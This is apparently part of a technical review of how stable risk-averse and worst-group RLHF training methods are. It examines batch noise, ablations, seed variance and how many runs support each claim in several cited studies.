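Developers often train a large model only once, so a method that works on average over many runs can still fail in the run they use. A stable method gives similar results when only the random seed changes, and it doesn't collapse partway through training. Worst-case objectives can make training less stable because each update relies on fewer outputs or people than in ordinary training.

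### Noise from discarded outputs

With $\alpha=0.1$, training on the tail keeps about 13 outputs from a batch of 128. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of outputs, so it is about $\sqrt{128/13}\approx3.1$ times as large as with the full batch. Restoring the original precision would take about ten times as many outputs per update.

Chaudhary and colleagues used milder settings for risk-averse RLHF. Their models continued film reviews from IMDB and comments from Jigsaw, a collection of Wikipedia discussion posts rated for toxicity. The table shows the same calculation for the strictest stage of these runs. The last row assumes that the larger model, GPT-J, used the same $\alpha$ as GPT-2.

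| Run | Batch | α | Outputs kept | Noise relative to a full batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews | 128 | 0.4 | 52 | 1.6 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia comments | 128 | 0.2 | 26 | 2.2 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | 8 | 0.4 | 4 | 5.7 |

Small batches also make the tail look better than it is, which shifts training towards ordinary outputs. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution, the worst 40% have a true mean of −0.97. The lowest 52 of 128 outputs average about −0.95, but the lowest four of eight average −0.73, partly because 40% of eight is 3.2, which is rounded up to four.

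Risk-averse RLHF shrinks the batch gradually, so the GPT-2 run on film reviews used batches as small as 52 outputs only in about the last ten of its 194 rounds. Over the whole run, it trained on nearly three-quarters of the outputs it generated. Its stability is therefore weak evidence that a run would be stable if it selected a small tail from the start.

### Good answers missing from the tail

Suppose a model turns an abusive opening into a civil comment one time in ten. A batch of 128 outputs will contain about 13 civil comments, but none are among the 26 lowest-scoring outputs. Training on only those 26 therefore never reinforces the civil comments the model can already write.

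Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* by introducing risk aversion gradually. Chaudhary and colleagues adapted this schedule and used full batches for the first 30 rounds. They also started from a model fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, which makes good answers more common from the beginning.

The PPO implementation may also help. It rescales the advantages, which measure how much better than expected the policy did, so that they average zero. This reinforces the least bad of the selected outputs, so the policy can still improve gradually.

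An ablation on film reviews varied the number of full-batch rounds and the risk level. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of positive reviews, so lower is better.

| Full-batch rounds | α | Mean reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.62 | 47.03 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.57 | 46.34 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 1.74 | 47.50 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 1.76 | 48.61 |

Cutting the full-batch period to one round slightly raised the reward, but this is a weak test of the gradual start because the batch still shrank slowly. After 30 rounds, that run was using about 116 of its 128 outputs. A run that kept only the 52 lowest-reward outputs from the first round onward would show whether the policy needs early successes.

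Lowering $\alpha$ raised both reward and perplexity. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute this trade-off partly to a high value of $\rho$, the fraction of training after which the batch reaches its smallest size. However, all four runs used $\rho=0.95$, and a higher value would delay the strictest stage.

### Learning curves of risk-averse RLHF

During training, the average return per token (the score from a sentiment or toxicity classifier minus the KL penalty) fell below that of ordinary RLHF. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the fall to the smaller number of high-return outputs in each batch. Averaging only the lowest returns would lower the mean even if the policy stayed the same. If returns are normally distributed, averaging the lowest 40% lowers it by 0.97 standard deviations.

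Once risk aversion began, the classifier's score, excluding the penalty, rose above that of ordinary RLHF, more clearly on film reviews than on Wikipedia comments. The higher score suggests that training continued to work by the classifiers' measure, but it doesn't rule out overoptimization, because the same classifiers scored the models during and after training.

An adjustable KL penalty restrained the policy. Its strength $\beta$ started at 0.2 and rose whenever the divergence exceeded a target of 6. Each round could change $\beta$ by at most 0.26%, so $\beta$ could rise only to about 0.33 over the film-review run and would have changed little during a sudden collapse.

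Output length did not collapse either, as the risk-averse policy produced about as many tokens as the ordinary one, or more, throughout training. Chaudhary and colleagues take this as a sign that it hadn't learned to repeat a word such as "great", but repetitive answers can also be long, so diversity is better evidence. On film reviews, the number of distinct two-token sequences divided by text length was 0.966 for both methods, whereas endless repetition of one word would bring it close to zero. This measure is calculated for each text separately, so it could miss a model that gives every review nearly the same ending.

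### Differences between random seeds

Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2 with three random seeds per method. The table compares the scores on the most negative or toxic prompts. It includes a third task, RealToxicityPrompts, which uses sentences from the web. The last column shows the gain divided by its standard error, calculated from the published standard deviations.

| Task | Gain over RLHF | SD, RLHF | SD, risk-averse | Gain ÷ standard error |
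|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 9.8 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 5.0 |

The toxicity gains are well outside the variation between seeds. The film-review gain is less certain, because with three runs per method a gain must be about 2.8 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level, and this one is smaller. The results also don't show whether risk aversion makes training more variable. The standard deviation was larger with risk aversion on two tasks and smaller on the third, and with so few runs one standard deviation would have to be about six times the other for the difference to be significant at the same level.

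Because of a bug in the supervised fine-tuning code, changing the seed had no effect at that stage. The three reinforcement learning runs therefore probably started from the same model, which would make their results vary less than if the whole procedure had been repeated with different seeds. More seeds would have been feasible, since a GPT-2 run took 52 minutes on average and ten would take less than nine hours.

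Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, only once. The run stopped at a 24-hour limit after covering 70% of the training data, so it could not show any instability that might have appeared later. To save memory, they also used a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference model, so the run is a poor guide to how the KL penalty would behave in a standard setup.

### A learned threshold instead of a fixed cut

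Liu and colleagues keep every output in the update and learn a threshold $\eta$ that separates the tail from the rest. Each output above the threshold raises it by one unit, and each one below lowers it by $1/\alpha-1$ units. At $\alpha=0.1$ that is nine units, so the threshold settles where one output in ten falls below it. Outputs above the threshold all get the same weight in the policy update, so the policy still learns from good answers but gives an excellent answer no more weight than an adequate one. Outputs below it lose weight in proportion to their shortfall divided by $\alpha$.

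When trained separately at each risk level, this method beat risk-averse RLHF in most cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that selecting a fixed number of low-scoring outputs can be less effective. But they ran risk-averse RLHF with its default settings on models it was not designed for, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

The learned threshold doesn't remove sampling noise. Liu and colleagues show that the error of their gradient estimates is of order

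$$\frac{1}{BN}+\frac{1}{B}$$

where $B$ is the number of prompts per update and $N$ the number of responses per prompt. They used 8 prompts and 32 responses. If both terms had the same constant, doubling the responses would reduce this sum by 1.5%, while doubling the prompts would halve it. Sampling more answers to the same few prompts therefore does little once $N$ is large.

### How many parameter sets the policy needs

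The risk-conditioned policy by Liu and colleagues covers a range of risk levels by adding several small sets of parameters to the attention layers. A separate network mixes these sets according to the requested $\alpha$. An ablation with Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) varied the number of sets. The table shows the average percentage change in tail score relative to using five sets. Safe-RLHF is a dataset for testing for harmful responses.

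| Parameter sets | Extra parameters | Safe-RLHF | Film reviews | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 million | −7.57 | −6.47 | −13.37 |
| 5 | 0.74 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.37 million | +0.39 | +3.24 | +3.48 |
| 32 | 4.73 million | −0.59 | −2.27 | −3.48 |

Gains level off after five sets, and scores are slightly lower with 32. Five may be enough because training used five risk levels, so the mixing network could use one set for each. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger numbers make optimisation harder, but the evidence for this is weak. On Safe-RLHF, the scores with 5, 16 and 32 sets differ by at most 0.12 at any risk level, while the reported standard deviations are around 0.2. Only the gain from one set to five on Safe-RLHF is clearly larger than the noise, with the score at $\alpha=0.2$ rising from 7.34 to 8.54.

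Training on three risk levels instead of five also made little difference. The Safe-RLHF scores changed by less than 0.2, even when the three levels covered only the stricter half of the range.

The extra parameters are cheap. The table compares the risk-conditioned policy with risk-averse RLHF at one fixed level.

| Model | Memory, fixed level | Memory, risk-conditioned | Hours per 1,000 updates, fixed level | Hours per 1,000 updates, risk-conditioned |
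|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 13 GiB | 15 GiB | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 43 GiB | 49 GiB | 2.4 | 3.0 |

Training the risk-conditioned version of the larger model for 10,000 updates takes 30 hours, whereas training five separate models would take 120. A developer could use the 90 hours saved to repeat the training with different random seeds.

Liu and colleagues used five seeds throughout, but the deviations they report are hard to interpret. They tested each model at four risk levels, and for the untrained base model the deviations at these levels are the same on Safe-RLHF and film reviews (0.09, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.16). This is unlikely because Safe-RLHF scores run from about −3 to 9 and film review scores run from 0 to 1.

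On film reviews at $\alpha=0.8$, the risk-conditioned policy scores 0.90 with a deviation of 0.20. Scores cannot exceed 1, so five runs could produce these figures only if at least one did far worse than the others, for example with four at 0.99 and one at 0.54. Either training occasionally fails badly or the deviation measures something other than variation between runs. The results for each seed would show which explanation is correct.

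### Switching groups or shifting weights gradually

MaxMin-RLHF bases each update entirely on the group with the lowest estimated reward, so a small estimation error can make it choose the wrong group. Suppose two groups' true average rewards differ by 0.1, individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the algorithm estimates each average from 128 independent outputs. The estimated difference then has a standard error of 0.125, and the algorithm picks the wrong group about one time in five.

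Such mistakes matter less if updates are small, because later updates can correct them. When the groups want opposite things, the mistakes are more serious because helping one group directly harms the other.

Group-robust DPO bases its weights on cumulative loss instead, so random errors from many updates partly cancel. Over 100 updates, the difference in the example adds up to 10, with a standard error of 1.25. The weights also moved slowly in the survey experiment by Ramesh and colleagues. At the start, one preference pair from China, the country with the least data, would have raised China's weight by about 1% before rescaling.

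When weights are updated gradually, a group keeps its extra weight for a while after it has caught up, so the weights can overshoot and training can circle around the solution. In the survey test, weight moved towards the two worst-served countries. This shows that the mechanism responded to their losses, but not that the weights had settled.

The method's correction for group size also affects stability. With a weight of 0.5, it multiplies updates by 2.5 for a group that supplies 20% of the data and by 50 for a group that supplies 1%. The average effect is the same for both groups, but the smaller group's comes from large updates that occur only about once in a hundred draws.

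Sampling all groups equally often would avoid these steps but repeat the smallest group's examples more often, which makes overfitting more likely. Ramesh and colleagues preferred their own scheme for its numerical stability, but in the survey data the multipliers at equal weights ranged only from about 0.7 to 1.6, so the scheme may not be as stable when a group supplies 1% of the data.

### Why worst-group training needs regularisation

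Minimising the worst group's training loss can also fail because a large network fits every group's training data almost perfectly. Researchers first studied this problem outside preference training. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found that the worst group's training loss was close to zero, like the other groups', but the model still performed badly on new examples from that group. Stronger penalties on the size of the parameters, or stopping training early, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

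DPO can have the same problem, because extra weight has little effect on examples the model has already memorised. Once the policy gives the chosen response an implied reward 5 points higher than the rejected one, the pair's contribution to the gradient falls to 0.7% of its maximum. Multiplying the group's weight by ten raises this only to 6.7%, about the same as an unweighted pair with a reward gap of 2.6.

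Preference training has several safeguards against instability. As written, the algorithm by Ramesh and colleagues returns the parameters to a fixed set of allowed values after every step. In their runs on survey data, they also tied the learning rate to the worst group's validation loss. Liu and colleagues, who train on output tails, freeze the base model and train only small additions. They also cap the gradient's size at 0.1 and set PPO's clipping range to 5%, which removes the incentive for larger changes in probability. Their paper lists the policy's learning rate as $10^{-4}$ in one place and $10^{-5}$ in another, so anyone trying to reproduce the training's stability would have to test both.

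Jian and Yang's 2026 comparison indirectly supports the diagnosis, since training Qwen to withstand small changes to the prompt's internal representation helped the worst group more than reweighting did. To test the role of regularisation directly, researchers would need to vary the KL penalty and training length under both average and worst-group objectives, then measure each group's accuracy on new prompts.

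### How many runs support each claim

A few successful runs provide little evidence about rare failures. If three runs out of three succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. That limit falls to 45% if five out of five succeed, and to 14% if twenty out of twenty do.

| Study | Model size | Runs behind each result | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues, GPT-2 | 117 million | 3 | 0.05 to 0.51 on the most negative or toxic prompts |
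| Chaudhary and colleagues, GPT-J | 6 billion | 1 | None |
| Liu and colleagues | 70 million to 8 billion | 5 | 0.16 to 0.27 on Safe-RLHF |
| Ramesh and colleagues, survey | 2 billion | 5 | Results shown in charts |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, larger test | 7 billion | Single figure published | None |
| Yan and colleagues | 8 billion | Single figure published | None |

The claim that risk-averse RLHF trains as steadily as ordinary RLHF is based on three runs of a very small model, and the only evidence that this holds at six billion parameters is one incomplete run. The win rates for MaxMin-RLHF with simulated groups and the finding by Yan and colleagues that pessimism helps more in longer training are also based on single results. Group-robust DPO and the risk-conditioned policy were each run five times, which is enough to reveal frequent failures but leaves a 59% chance of missing a failure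 that occurs in one run out of ten.
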